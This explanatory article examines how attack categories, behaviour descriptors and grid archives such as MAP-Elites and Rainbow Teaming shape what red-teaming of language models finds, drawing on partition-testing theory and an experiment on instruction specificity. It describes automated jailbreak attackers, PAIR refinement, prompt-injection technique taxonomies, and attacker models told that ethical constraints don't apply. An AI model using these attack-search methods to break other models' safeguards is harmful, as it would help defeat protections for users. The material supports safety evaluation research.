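# How the division of the attack space shapes what safety red-teaming finds, and how to choose behaviour descriptors

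## Red-teaming, attack categories and behaviour descriptors

Red-teaming means probing an AI system for inputs that make it behave harmfully or break its rules. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central evaluation method for generative AI. Both people and other AI models can do the probing. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) treats the two as complementary because people bring creativity and tend to write what real users would write, while an automated attacker can try far more prompts.

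A red-teaming exercise has three roles. The target is the model under test, the attacker writes the inputs, and the judge decides from the target's response whether an attack succeeded. The attacker and the judge can each be a person or a model. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. If an attacker sends 200 prompts and the judge marks 30 of the responses as harmful, the ASR is 15%.

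The attack success rate is less reliable than it looks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each prompt-response pair, and distinguishes it from the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response violates company policy. The judge approximates that ruling, often poorly. The rate also depends on what counts as a try. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, so the rate per attempt can be far lower than the rate per goal after several attempts. Some researchers also compute the rate over a stored collection of their best attacks, which normally gives a higher figure than computing it over every attack they sent.

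The attack space is the set of all inputs an attacker could send within the rules of the exercise. For a chatbot that accepts free text, this space is so large that testers can try only a tiny fraction of it, so organisers divide it into categories, such as type of harm or style of attack, and work through those.

### Where the categories come in

Red-teaming exercises use categories to write the instructions, allocate attempts, choose which attacks to keep, and score the results. An exercise may use the same list for all four or different lists.

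Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual, 190 automated) and found that their instructions vary along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples, definitions of harm and how narrowly they name a risk. Some instructions only ask people to make the AI behave badly, while others name one risk area and list its subcategories. An attacker given a list of eight harms will mostly look for those eight. As Feffer and colleagues put it, "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." Readers often cannot check that decision, because some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

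Next, red-teamers need a rule for dividing up the effort. An organiser may give each of ten risk categories a hundred attempts, or an automated search may send more attempts to the categories where it has found little. Without such a rule, a search can keep repeating whatever works. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same effective family of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, lists variety of attack types as one of its design goals, even among attacks with the same aim. But talking about families or types already assumes some way of sorting attacks.

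A search that produces thousands of attacks also needs a rule for which ones to store. If it stores one attack per category, it keeps only one of two fraud attacks, even when they are quite different, yet it keeps two nearly identical texts if their labels differ.

Scoring can also depend on the risk categories. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which searches a grid of risk categories and attack styles, used two automated judges. GPT-4, with a special prompt, counted any unsafe response as a success. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted a success only if the response violated the risk category the attack was labelled with. A fraud attack that draws a hateful reply with no fraud in it should therefore succeed under GPT-4's rule and fail under Llama Guard's.

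Averaging matters too. An overall ASR is a weighted sum over categories,

ASR = Σ w(c) · a(c),

where w(c) is the share of attacks in category c and a(c) is the success rate there. Say that 90% of fraud attacks succeed against some target and 10% of self-harm attacks. With 80 fraud attacks and 20 self-harm attacks the ASR is 74%; with 50 of each it is 50%. The target is the same in both cases. For Chouldechova and colleagues the mix of goals is part of what a rate measures, along with the success criterion and the conditions of the attack, so two rates that rest on different mixes are estimates of different quantities.

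### Partitions, cells and descriptors

A partition is a division of the attack space into categories. Strictly, the categories must not overlap and must together cover the whole space. Lists used in practice rarely meet both conditions. For example, a request in the voice of a police chief is both role play and an appeal to authority. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, criticises two existing lists of attack techniques, the HackAPrompt ontology and the list from the US standards institute NIST, because their categories overlap.

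Most grid-based searches combine several lists, called axes. A cell is one combination of values, with one value from each axis. The Rainbow Teaming grid has ten risk categories on one axis and ten attack styles on the other, which makes 100 cells. Adding a third axis with five languages would make 500. Grain is how finely an axis is divided. "Physical harm" is coarse, "loss of life" is finer, and instructions for making one particular poison are finer still. Numerical axes such as prompt length also have a grain, because someone has to choose the cut points.

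Together the axes make up a behaviour descriptor, the set of features a search uses to distinguish kinds of attack. It can describe the prompt (what is requested, how the request is phrased, how long the prompt is), the response (the kind of harm it contains), or the whole interaction (how many turns passed before the target complied, or which tools an agent used).

These choices can sort the same attacks quite differently. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from outside language models. It describes a search for situations in which trained controllers fail, including one controller that had to land a simulated spacecraft. The test input was the initial force on the craft, but the descriptor was the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Two very different pushes could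 therefore fall into the same cell, and two similar pushes into different cells. Similarly, in red-teaming, two differently worded prompts can draw the same harmful answer. A descriptor of the wording separates these prompts, but a descriptor of the response does not.

Researchers must also choose whether to categorise an attack before or after it is written. With a measured descriptor, the attacker writes first and a classifier then assigns the category from the finished attack or the response. With a prescribed descriptor, the search picks the category first and prompts the attacker for an attack that fits (for example, "fraud, in slang"). Samvelyan and colleagues use prescribed descriptors because classifiers make mistakes, an attacker model may neglect whole categories if it isn't assigned one, and a search that picks the category in advance can avoid further attempts on cells that already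 hold a strong attack.

The drawback is that the label records only the intended attack. If the attacker model drifts and writes its "slang" attack in ordinary prose, the grid still shows slang as tried. A measured descriptor avoids this error but introduces the classifier's errors, and it allows the attacker to neglect parts of the grid that are hard to fill.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Many searches that use behaviour descriptors are quality-diversity searches, which aim to find a large set of good solutions that differ along features the user has chosen. Ordinary optimisation looks for the single best solution, and some variants look for several separate peaks. A quality-diversity search tries to fill every region of the feature space, including regions where even the best available solution is mediocre (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, 2020).

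The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, developed with examples from robotics. The user supplies a score function, the axes and their grain. The grid of cells is the archive, and the best solution so far in a cell is that cell's elite. The algorithm then runs as follows, with attacks as the solutions:

1. Start the archive. Generate a batch of random attacks, score each one, and put it in its cell. If several land in the same cell, keep only the best.
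2. Pick a parent. Choose one of the filled cells at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy. In the original algorithm this means a random change or a mixture of two elites; in red-teaming a language model can do the rewriting.
4. Score the newcomer, by sending it to the target and rating the response.
5. Find its cell, by computing its descriptor.
6. If that cell is empty, or if the newcomer scores higher than the elite there, the newcomer takes the place. Otherwise discard it.

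Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. Suppose the parent is a role-play attack for fraud that scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the altered copy is a slang attack for fraud that scores 0.3. An optimiser that kept only the highest-scoring attack would discard the copy. MAP-Elites compares the copy only with the elite in the fraud-and-slang cell, so if that cell is empty, the weak attack stays and may later become the parent of a better one. Mouret and Clune saw something similar in what they called preliminary experiments with small neural networks, where good solutions often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid.

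In symbols, let x be an attack, f(x) its score and d(x) its descriptor. The aim is:

for each descriptor value z, find the x with d(x) = z that maximises f(x).

In the original setting, nobody knows d(x) before running x, so treating each cell as a separate optimisation problem would waste every candidate that landed in a different cell. Mouret and Clune remark that if one could move directly through the feature space, MAP-Elites would be unnecessary and exhaustive search would do. A prescribed descriptor comes fairly close to that situation, since one can request an attack for each cell. The remaining benefit of MAP-Elites is that a good attack from one cell can be reused to build attacks for another.

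A cell may stay empty at the end of a run because no solution with its features exists, for example when it combines the shortest bracket of prompt length with a style that needs a long story. It may also stay empty because solutions exist but the search failed to find one. We can't tell which from the archive alone.

### Archive coverage and QD-score

Archive coverage is the share of cells that hold an elite, but the denominator varies between papers. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) divides the number of filled cells by the total number of cells in the archive. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, which in practice has to be estimated.

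Coverage doesn't measure how good the elites are. The QD-score takes their quality into account by adding up the elites' scores and counting an empty cell as zero (Pugh and colleagues, 2016, *Quality Diversity*). Scores must not be negative, as *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (2022) states explicitly, because otherwise filling an empty cell could lower the total.

Take a grid with two risk categories and two attack styles. The judge rates harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counts 0.5 or more as a success. Two made-up archives might look like this:

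| Cell | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fraud, slang | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Self-harm, role play | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Self-harm, slang | empty | 0.4 |
| Archive coverage | 75% | 100% |
| QD-score | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| ASR over stored attacks | 67% | 0% |

Archive B has perfect coverage and not one successful attack. Coverage can therefore mean the share of cells tried or the share in which an attack succeeded, and a percentage alone doesn't show which. Real runs can also reach full coverage with many poor solutions. Pugh and colleagues ran simulated robots through a maze and sorted their routes into 1,024 cells. Most MAP-Elites runs with that descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Three runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 although every cell was full, because many of the elites were robots circling inside a dead end.

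If we merge the two attack styles in Archive A, only the risk categories remain. The fraud cell keeps its score of 0.9 and the self-harm cell its score of 0.1. Coverage rises from 75% to 100%, the QD-score falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and the ASR over stored attacks falls from 67% to 50%, although nobody has sent the target a new prompt. Published figures also depend on the grid. For example, *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports behavioural coverage of up to 63% from a MAP-Elites search of three language models, and that figure describes those models on a particular grid.

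A different descriptor can change what a search finds as well as how its results are recorded, and the controller experiments give a first indication of how much. Mazouni and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with four different pairs of descriptor features and the same budget of 5,000 tests. MAP-Elites found 30% more faults than random testing with one pair, but as little as 11.5% more with another. Novelty Search, a related algorithm that rewards difference and ignores quality, ranged from finding about 90% more faults than random testing to about 20% fewer.

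In their spacecraft experiments, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failed landings than random testing did, but the states in which those failures ended were less spread out. Mazouni and colleagues think the craft first touched down in many different places, which the descriptor recorded, and then kept hitting the same edge of the terrain. The search had found many kinds of failure by the chosen descriptor, though a descriptor based on the end state, also a reasonable choice, would have shown much the same failure many times.

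The size of the effect may be quite different for language models than for landing craft, but the same question applies. If the organisers of a red-teaming exercise had chosen other categories, would they have reported other failures, and how would anyone know?

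## Theory: why the same effort finds different failures under different divisions

Categories can change what a red-teaming exercise finds in five ways. Organisers spread a limited number of attempts over the categories, so the categories determine where the effort goes. A search that stores one attack per cell discards the other attacks that land there. The stored attacks become the parents of later ones, so discarding an attack early can affect the rest of the search. The attacker reads the name of the category and writes an attack to fit it. The judge may count a success only if the harm in the response matches the category assigned to the attack.

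Few exercises involve all five, though a grid search such as Rainbow Teaming can. People working through a list of harms have a budget and a list of names, but no archive or parents. In *AutoPI*, an attacker model writes one attack for every sub-technique on a list, and the benchmark's own check determines whether the agent carried out the planted goal, so there can be no mismatch between harm and label.

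### Spreading a fixed budget over cells

Suppose the attack space holds 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them make the target fail, and the testers can afford 100 tests. They draw prompts at random and may draw the same one twice. Each test misses with probability 0.99, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Now the testers divide the prompts into ten cells and run ten tests in each. If θ(i) is the share of failing prompts in cell i and n(i) is the number of tests there, the chance of finding at least one failure becomes

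1 − Π (1 − θ(i))^n(i),

where Π means multiplying over all the cells. The target, the failing prompts and the number of tests are the same in every row of this table. Only the borders of the cells move.

| Division | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| No cells, 100 random tests | 63% | 1 |
| Ten cells of 10,000, one of which holds all the failures | 65% | 1 |
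| One cell of 1,000 that contains exactly the failures, nine cells of 11,000 | 100% | 10 |
| One cell of 91,000 that holds all the failures, nine cells of 1,000 | about 10% | 0.11 |

With equal cells, a tenth of the prompts in the cell containing the failures cause one, so ten tests there have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of finding at least one failure. When a cell contains exactly the failures, every test in it finds one. In the last row, the testers run 90 of their 100 tests in nine cells that contain no failures. They run the other ten in the cell with 91% of the prompts and all of the failures, where each test has a 1 in 91 chance of finding one.

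*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes a way to put such results on one scale by calculating the failure rate at which purely random tests would do equally well. For the last row, that rate is about 0.11%. Someone who mistook those 100 tests for random ones would think the target about nine times safer than it is.

### Random testing against partition testing

Software testers have argued about the merits of partition testing and random testing since the 1970s. Partition testing is any method that divides a program's possible inputs into classes and takes at least one test from each. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute to two books. Myers (1979) thought random testing was probably the poorest way to design tests, while Thayer and colleagues (1978) recommended it for the final testing of a program.

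Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random and partition testing by simulation. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe the set-up as 25 or 50 classes with one test in each. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, even though these conditions should suit partition testing, since in most classes nearly all inputs pass or nearly all fail. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

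Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the failure rates. Partition testing always did better, but random testing was at least 80% as effective in every case. They then looked for conditions that would give partition testing a clear lead. Making each class more uniform hardly helped. Making the failure-prone classes small helped more, because random tests then seldom reached them. In one such setting, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. When class size and failure rate were unrelated, the figures were 68% and 58%.

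Hamlet and Taylor also simulated one exposed class alongside 24 hidden ones, which random tests rarely hit. If each hidden class had at least a 1 in 100 chance that all its inputs would fail, partition testing was clearly better at low overall failure rates. If the chance was only 1 in 1,000, random testing was significantly better, because partition testing spent nearly all its effort on classes that contained no failures. They concluded that the advantage of partition testing comes only from sampling more heavily where failures can occur.

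This undercuts the usual reason for dividing inputs, that members of a class behave alike, so one can stand for the rest. Red-teamers often make the same assumption, for example that a few role-play attacks for fraud represent all the others. Hamlet and Taylor propose "suspicion testing", which puts extra tests on parts of a program that someone has reason to distrust, such as code that was written by the least experienced programmer, failed an inspection, was changed late in the design, or makes its designer uneasy. The equivalent in red-teaming would be a category built around a suspected weak spot, such as a recently added tool, instead of another heading from the usage policy.

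Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced simulation with a formal model. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, partition testing does well when at least one class is dense with failures. When every class has a low failure rate and the testers run too few tests in the wrong ones, it can be many times weaker than random testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Hamlet and Taylor also doubted the model they inherited, because its average failure rate of about 4% was far too high for released software, though an attacker trying to break a chatbot may well succeed more often than that.

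Their title refers to a separate problem, which is what we can conclude when testing finds no failures. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, we need about 4.6 million successful runs drawn from normal use. If the program passes one test in each of 100 classes, we can be highly confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 25. The same arithmetic applies to a grid of 100 cells with one unsuccessful attack in each. Even this bound holds only if those attacks resemble random draws from the use we care about.

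Dividing the inputs also makes it harder to give assurance about the whole. If we want at most a 0.1% chance that a failure remains anywhere in ten cells, and we treat the cells as independent, each cell can have only about a 0.01% chance of containing one. Hamlet and Taylor call this "divide and founder", although they consider the model behind it more questionable than their main one.

### Sampling in proportion to cell size

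Allocating tests to cells in proportion to their size never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. Weyuker and Jeng proved this for cells of equal size that receive equal numbers of tests, and Chen and Yu extended the result to cells of unequal size.

The proof is short. Let p(i) be the share of all prompts that lie in cell i, and let the cell receive n · p(i) of the n tests. The chance that every test misses is

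Π (1 − θ(i))^(n · p(i)) = [Π (1 − θ(i))^p(i)]^n.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' miss rates. It is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, Σ p(i) · (1 − θ(i)). That arithmetic mean equals 1 − θ, where θ is the overall failure rate. So the chance of finding no failures is at most (1 − θ)^n, which is the chance for random testing. The two chances are equal when every cell has the same failure rate.

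On the bad grid from the table, proportional sampling puts 91 tests in the large cell and one in each of the others, and the chance of finding a failure rises from 10% back to 63%. On the grid where a cell of 1,000 contains all the failures and nothing else, that cell gets one test, which is certain to find a failure.

Chen and Yu later proved the converse, that any other allocation does worse than random testing for some possible arrangement of failures. Intuitively, some cell must get less than its share, and all the failures might be in that cell. Since a cell's share is often not a whole number of tests, Chen and colleagues describe an approximation that gives every cell one test, then gives each further test to whichever cell has the lowest sampling rate so far.

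The guarantee is limited, because under proportional sampling the expected number of failures found is n · θ, the same as for random testing, whatever the partition. In a study on published programs with deliberately planted errors, a version that used as many equal cells as tests beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. Ntafos (1998) objected that proportional sampling makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one. Chen and colleagues reply that they recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures lie and want protection against a very bad result, and that they never called it the best allocation. A tester with good reason to suspect a particular region can do much better by putting extra tests there, though the suspicion may be wrong.

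### The assumptions behind the theorems

These results assume that the cells don't overlap, that they cover all inputs, and that the tester knows their relative sizes. They also assume that tests within a cell are independent, uniform random draws with replacement. Red-teaming with an adaptive attacker, one that changes its attacks in response to what the target does, breaks most of these assumptions.

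Size is the hardest to define or measure. Nobody knows whether there are more possible fraud prompts than self-harm prompts, or what it would mean to count them, so "in proportion to size" has no obvious meaning. Each category's share of real traffic could be used instead, but Chen and colleagues list objections to relying on normal use even for ordinary software: the figures may not exist for a new product, they change, and they differ between groups of users. They also cite the argument that rare inputs need testing because normal use seldom reaches them. This argument is stronger for attackers, who look for unusual inputs on purpose.

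Overlap is easier to deal with, at least in theory. If role play and appeal to authority overlap, we can split them into three cells: role play only, authority only, and both. Hamlet and Taylor point out that sampling the two original categories tests the shared part more heavily. This helps if failures are common there and wastes tests otherwise.

Attackers also don't draw attacks uniformly. A language model or a person asked for a fraud attack will write some kinds much more often than others. When the attacker uses feedback, the attempts aren't independent either. Böhme (2018) presents *STADS*, a statistical framework that treats software testing like the discovery of species. He notes that in search-based testing, later finds depend on how well earlier inputs scored. He calls the result adaptive bias and looks for ways to estimate undiscovered failures despite it.

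Whether tests are drawn with replacement matters least. A sensible attacker won't repeat a prompt that has just failed, but in simulations that Chen and colleagues report, drawing with or without replacement made almost no difference after adjusting for the number of distinct tests, even with only a few hundred possible inputs. It may be more useful to ask what to count. In *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, Leung, Tse and colleagues propose measuring the expected number of distinct failures, which gives no credit for finding the same failure again.

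The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically carry over to red-teaming. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) had to prove it separately even for metamorphic testing, a closely related technique that runs a program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Their proof still assumes that cells don't overlap. For adaptive attackers, the older results are best read as describing what can go wrong when attempts and failures lie in different places. The 10% row of the table doesn't depend on the details of sampling theory.

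### Leaving a class out

A category that nobody listed gets no tests at all unless attacks stray into it. *AutoPI* gives a simple inequality for this case. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a best-effort attacker restricted to class c of attack techniques. Let C be the set of all classes and S the set that an evaluation tests. A target is only as robust as its weakest class, so the evaluation reports the lowest R(c) in S, and

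min of R(c) over S ≥ min of R(c) over C.

This holds because C contains everything in S, so adding the missing classes can lower the minimum but can't raise it. If the survival rates are 90%, 80% and 40% and the evaluation omits the last class, the measured minimum is 80% when the true minimum is 40%. The two sides are equal only if S contains a class as weak as the weakest in C.

The inequality holds for minimums but not for averages. The average over all three classes is 70%. Leaving out the weakest class raises it to 85%, but leaving out the strongest lowers it to 60%, which makes the target look worse than it is. A headline attack success rate is an average, so omitting a class can raise or lower it.

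Even the minimum over all classes may overstate the target's robustness. Suppose there are two scenarios and two classes, and each class breaks only one scenario, a different one in each case. Survival is 50% in each class, so the minimum is 50%, but an attacker who can switch between classes breaks both scenarios, and survival is zero. This is one reason not to treat the lowest R(c) as the target's robustness, and *AutoPI* uses it only as an illustration. C is also a list that somebody wrote, so both sides of the inequality omit any attack technique outside it.

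*AutoPI* cites results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on one set of tool-use scenarios as evidence that the gap can be large. With 150 attempts and a free choice of technique, an adaptive attacker failed to break the model in 60% of the scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, it failed in only 36%. In principle, the unrestricted attacker should do at least as well, because it could have chosen that technique too. It evidently didn't explore the technique enough, which means that a nominally unrestricted search can also leave out part of a class.

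### Keeping one attack per cell

So far the categories have only affected which attacks the target receives. In a search with one elite per cell, they also decide which of the successful attacks anyone will see afterwards. Suppose a search has found these six, described by risk category, attack style and language:

- fraud, role play, English
- fraud, role play, Zulu
- fraud, slang, English
- self-harm, role play, English
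- self-harm, role play, Zulu
- self-harm, slang, Zulu

Any two of the three axes make a grid of four cells, and the six attacks fill all four, so archive coverage is 100% for every pair of axes. But each cell keeps only one attack, so two of the six are discarded, and which two depends on the axes.

| Axes of the grid | Attacks that compete for the same cell |
|---|---|
| Risk category and attack style | English and Zulu role play for fraud; English and Zulu role play for self-harm |
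| Risk category and language | Role play and slang for fraud in English; role play and slang for self-harm in Zulu |
| Attack style and language | Fraud and self-harm as role play in English; fraud and self-harm as role play in Zulu |

Using all three axes gives eight cells. The archive keeps all six attacks, but two cells are empty (fraud in Zulu slang and self-harm in English slang), so its coverage is 75%, the lowest of the four archives.

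A grid can discard every attack of one style. Suppose it divides attacks by risk category and language, and role play scores higher than slang in both cells where they compete. All four attacks left in the archive then use role play. A developer who reads the archive sees a full grid and no sign that slang works, although the search found two successful slang attacks. The developer might then train the model against role play alone.

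Whether a new prompt replaces the stored one normally depends on how harmful a response it draws, not on how novel it is. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which gives a later account of Rainbow Teaming, describes a judge that compares the target's responses to the two prompts and picks the prompt that better meets the adversarial goal, for example by drawing a more toxic answer. An attack that works in a new way but draws a slightly milder response is therefore not kept.

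Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the grid limits how many prompts their method can produce, and suggest adding features or categories, or storing several prompts in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores every prompt that qualifies, which would keep all six attacks in the example on any of the grids. It wouldn't help with attacks that the search never generated, and when a cell holds hundreds of prompts, there must still be a way to tell them apart. Adding features or categories creates more cells, which leaves less of the same budget for each one.

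### Parents and later finds

A discarded attack also can't be rewritten into new attacks. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, each step of Rainbow Teaming draws a prompt from the archive and, separately, a descriptor for the new prompt. The attacker then rewrites the old prompt to fit the new descriptor. The method works this way because a prompt that succeeds for criminal planning, for example, may need only small changes to succeed for hacking.

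The archive now holds four role-play attacks, so every new attack descends from role play. Because style isn't one of the axes, the search never prompts the attacker for slang, and slang will reappear only if the attacker happens to write some. Fraud in Zulu slang may work against the target, but the search can no longer find it in the obvious way, by translating the English slang attack. A grid with attack style and language as its axes would have kept both slang attacks, since neither would have had a competitor in its cell.

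How much this matters depends on whether similar attacks tend to succeed together. In ordinary software, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, many researchers have independently found that failing inputs cluster in connected regions. With two numerical inputs, the failures may form a strip, a block or scattered points, and strips and blocks are more common. If one input fails, its neighbours probably fail too. Likewise, the neighbours of a passing input probably pass, so adaptive random testing picks each new test as far as it can from those that have passed. Chen and colleagues describe a trial on twelve programs. In nine of them, this method needed far fewer tests than random testing (up to 50% fewer) to find a first failure. In the other three, the failures were scattered points and the gain was not statistically significant.

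A grid search uses clustering in the opposite direction, by starting from attacks that already work. If successes cluster, losing the only attack in a region is a serious setback, because finding that region again may take many attempts. If successes are scattered, a working attack is little help in finding others, so losing it hardly matters. With text, though, "near" has no fixed meaning. Two prompts may share a style but no words, or share nearly all their words but request different things. A small change for the attacker, such as translating a prompt, can cross the whole language axis of a grid.

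Even two runs with the same axes may keep different early attacks by chance and then diverge. A difference between two grids after one run each could therefore come from the grids or from luck, so measuring the effect of a descriptor requires several runs with each grid.

### Matching the harm to the label

Suppose the attacker sends 100 prompts labelled "fraud". Thirty responses help with fraud, twenty contain hateful material but no fraud, and fifty are harmless. The attack success rate is 50% if the judge counts any harm, but 30% if it counts only the assigned harm. If the organisers had used a single category for fraud and hate, the rate would have been 50% under either judge.

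Both rules are defensible. If someone wants to know whether the target helps with fraud, counting the hateful responses would wrongly show a weakness in that category. But discarding them loses twenty findings for someone who wants to know how the target can go wrong. The sensible course is to record both the harm the attacker was after and the harm that occurred.

If a search applies the strict rule while it is running, the rule affects which prompts the search keeps as well as the score. The search is likely to discard the twenty off-target prompts as failed attacks, and discarded prompts never become parents. With a measured descriptor based on the response, the same prompts would land in the hate cell and could stay there.

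### What the category's name does

In partition-testing theory, a cell is a set of inputs, so renaming it changes nothing. In red-teaming, however, the cell's name usually goes into the instructions, and the attacker, whether a person or a model, writes whatever attacks the name brings to mind.

Suppose that an attacker model asked for "fraud" prompts writes requests for phishing emails 95% of the time and for fake invoices 5% of the time, and that the target refuses every phishing request but complies with every fake-invoice request. Ten tests under the heading "fraud" find the weakness with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If invoice fraud has its own heading, ten tests there will almost certainly find it. The probability depends on how often the attacker model writes fake-invoice requests, not on how many such prompts the attack space contains.

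*AutoPI* depends on this effect. It requires a taxonomy to have, among other properties, classes that don't overlap and units concrete enough for a language model to write an attack from each. A heading such as "manipulation" might be a correct category but give the attacker too little detail to write an attack.

How a category is defined can matter as much as its name. Some of the instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed don't define what counts as harmful, some define it in one line, and others give a taxonomy with criteria for each category. Two exercises can therefore publish identical category lists that include "fraud" and still lead their attackers to try different attacks.

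A more specific name also has the drawback of steering attempts towards what the organisers already had in mind and away from the rest of the category. A list of well-known frauds may therefore yield more successful attempts but fewer unexpected ones than the word "fraud" alone. The partition theorems can't predict how a name will affect a given attacker, because a cell's name has no effect on a uniform draw from it.

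## Experiments that change the named category and hold the attacker fixed

Researchers can measure how a category's name affects an attacker by changing the name and keeping the attacker the same. Feffer and colleagues did this with simulated red-teaming. They had one attacker model write attacks from 45 different sets of instructions and compared how often the attacks succeeded.

The experiment builds on their review of red-teaming instructions. Apart from specificity, length, examples and definitions of harm, the dimensions they found mostly concern the exercise around the text:

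- who the testers are
- which system they attack, and through what interface
- what they may not do
- whether they also judge the responses
- how the organisers evaluate results
- what format the reports take
- how much time or how many queries the testers get
- whether they work at the same time
- what they receive in return

The review also found that people and models get different instructions. People usually get an objective, sometimes a few suggested topics, and often rules about what not to do. Models typically get a role to play and a required output format, and often a statement that ethical constraints don't apply to them. So if a human exercise and an automated one find different weaknesses, the instructions may be part of the reason.

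### Design of the experiment

Feffer and colleagues started with five real instruction texts from exercises with human testers, ranging from 73 to 373 words. The texts came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each text for every combination of three risk domains and three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets of instructions. The domains and levels came from a published taxonomy of AI harms.

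| Low specificity | Medium specificity | High specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy harm | Loss of intellectual property or copyright | The same, with a long passage from a named novel as the example |
| Physical harm | Loss of life | The same, with instructions for making one poison as the example |
| Psychological harm | Self-harm | The same, with one method of self-harm as the example |

GLM-4.7-Flash then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set. The prompts didn't work when sent unchanged, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, a method in which the attacker model repeatedly rewrites a prompt using a score for the target's last response. The five targets, all with open weights, were three Mistral models, a compressed version of GLM-5.2, and GLM-4.7-Flash itself.

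That makes 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every response on a scale from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rates below are shares of the valid attacks.

### Success rates by specificity

| Risk domain | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| Autonomy harm | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
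| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

With all domains combined, the success rate falls at medium specificity and partly recovers at high specificity. The recovery comes entirely from psychological harm, where the most specific instructions succeed most often. For autonomy and physical harm, the rate falls as the instructions become more specific.

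Feffer and colleagues think that specific instructions focus the attacker's search, and that this lowers the success rate when the target is well defended against the named harm or when the topic leaves too few attacks to try. The clearest case is GLM-5.2, where the attacker's success rate fell from 13.9% to 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life instead of physical harm.

Other targets fit the explanation less well. The success rate of physical-harm attacks against Mistral Small rose from 11.5% to 15.7% as the instructions became more specific. The combined physical-harm rate for the five targets fell at both steps, but no single target's rate did. The autonomy-harm rate fell at both steps for only two targets. The psychological-harm pattern is more consistent, since all five targets had their lowest rate at medium specificity, though the difference was tiny for GLM-4.7-Flash. The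 figures for single targets have margins of error of roughly two to four percentage points, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, advice to keep physical-harm categories broad would suit GLM-5.2 but might be wrong for Mistral Small.

### The statistical model

To separate the effect of specificity from the effects of the other choices, Feffer and colleagues fitted a generalised linear mixed model. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, the model has the form

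log(p / (1 − p)) = a + effects of specificity, length, examples and harm definitions + u(domain) + v(template) + w(target).

The terms u, v and w raise or lower the odds for a particular risk domain, source text (template) or target. All four instruction properties were statistically significant predictors of success. Success was most likely with low specificity, then high, then medium.

The p-values probably make the result look more certain than it is. The model has no term for the individual set of instructions, so it treats up to 500 attacks from the same set as independent evidence about a level of specificity. Each combination of domain and level has only five sets. The model also assumes that specificity has the same effect in every domain, which the table above contradicts.

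### Risk domain against target model

The same model lets us compare the effects of risk domain and target. The standard deviation, in log-odds, is 0.214 for the domain terms and 0.273 for the target terms. A typical change of risk domain therefore multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24 (e^0.214), and a typical change of target by about 1.31 (e^0.273). If 17% of attacks succeed initially, the first change raises the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

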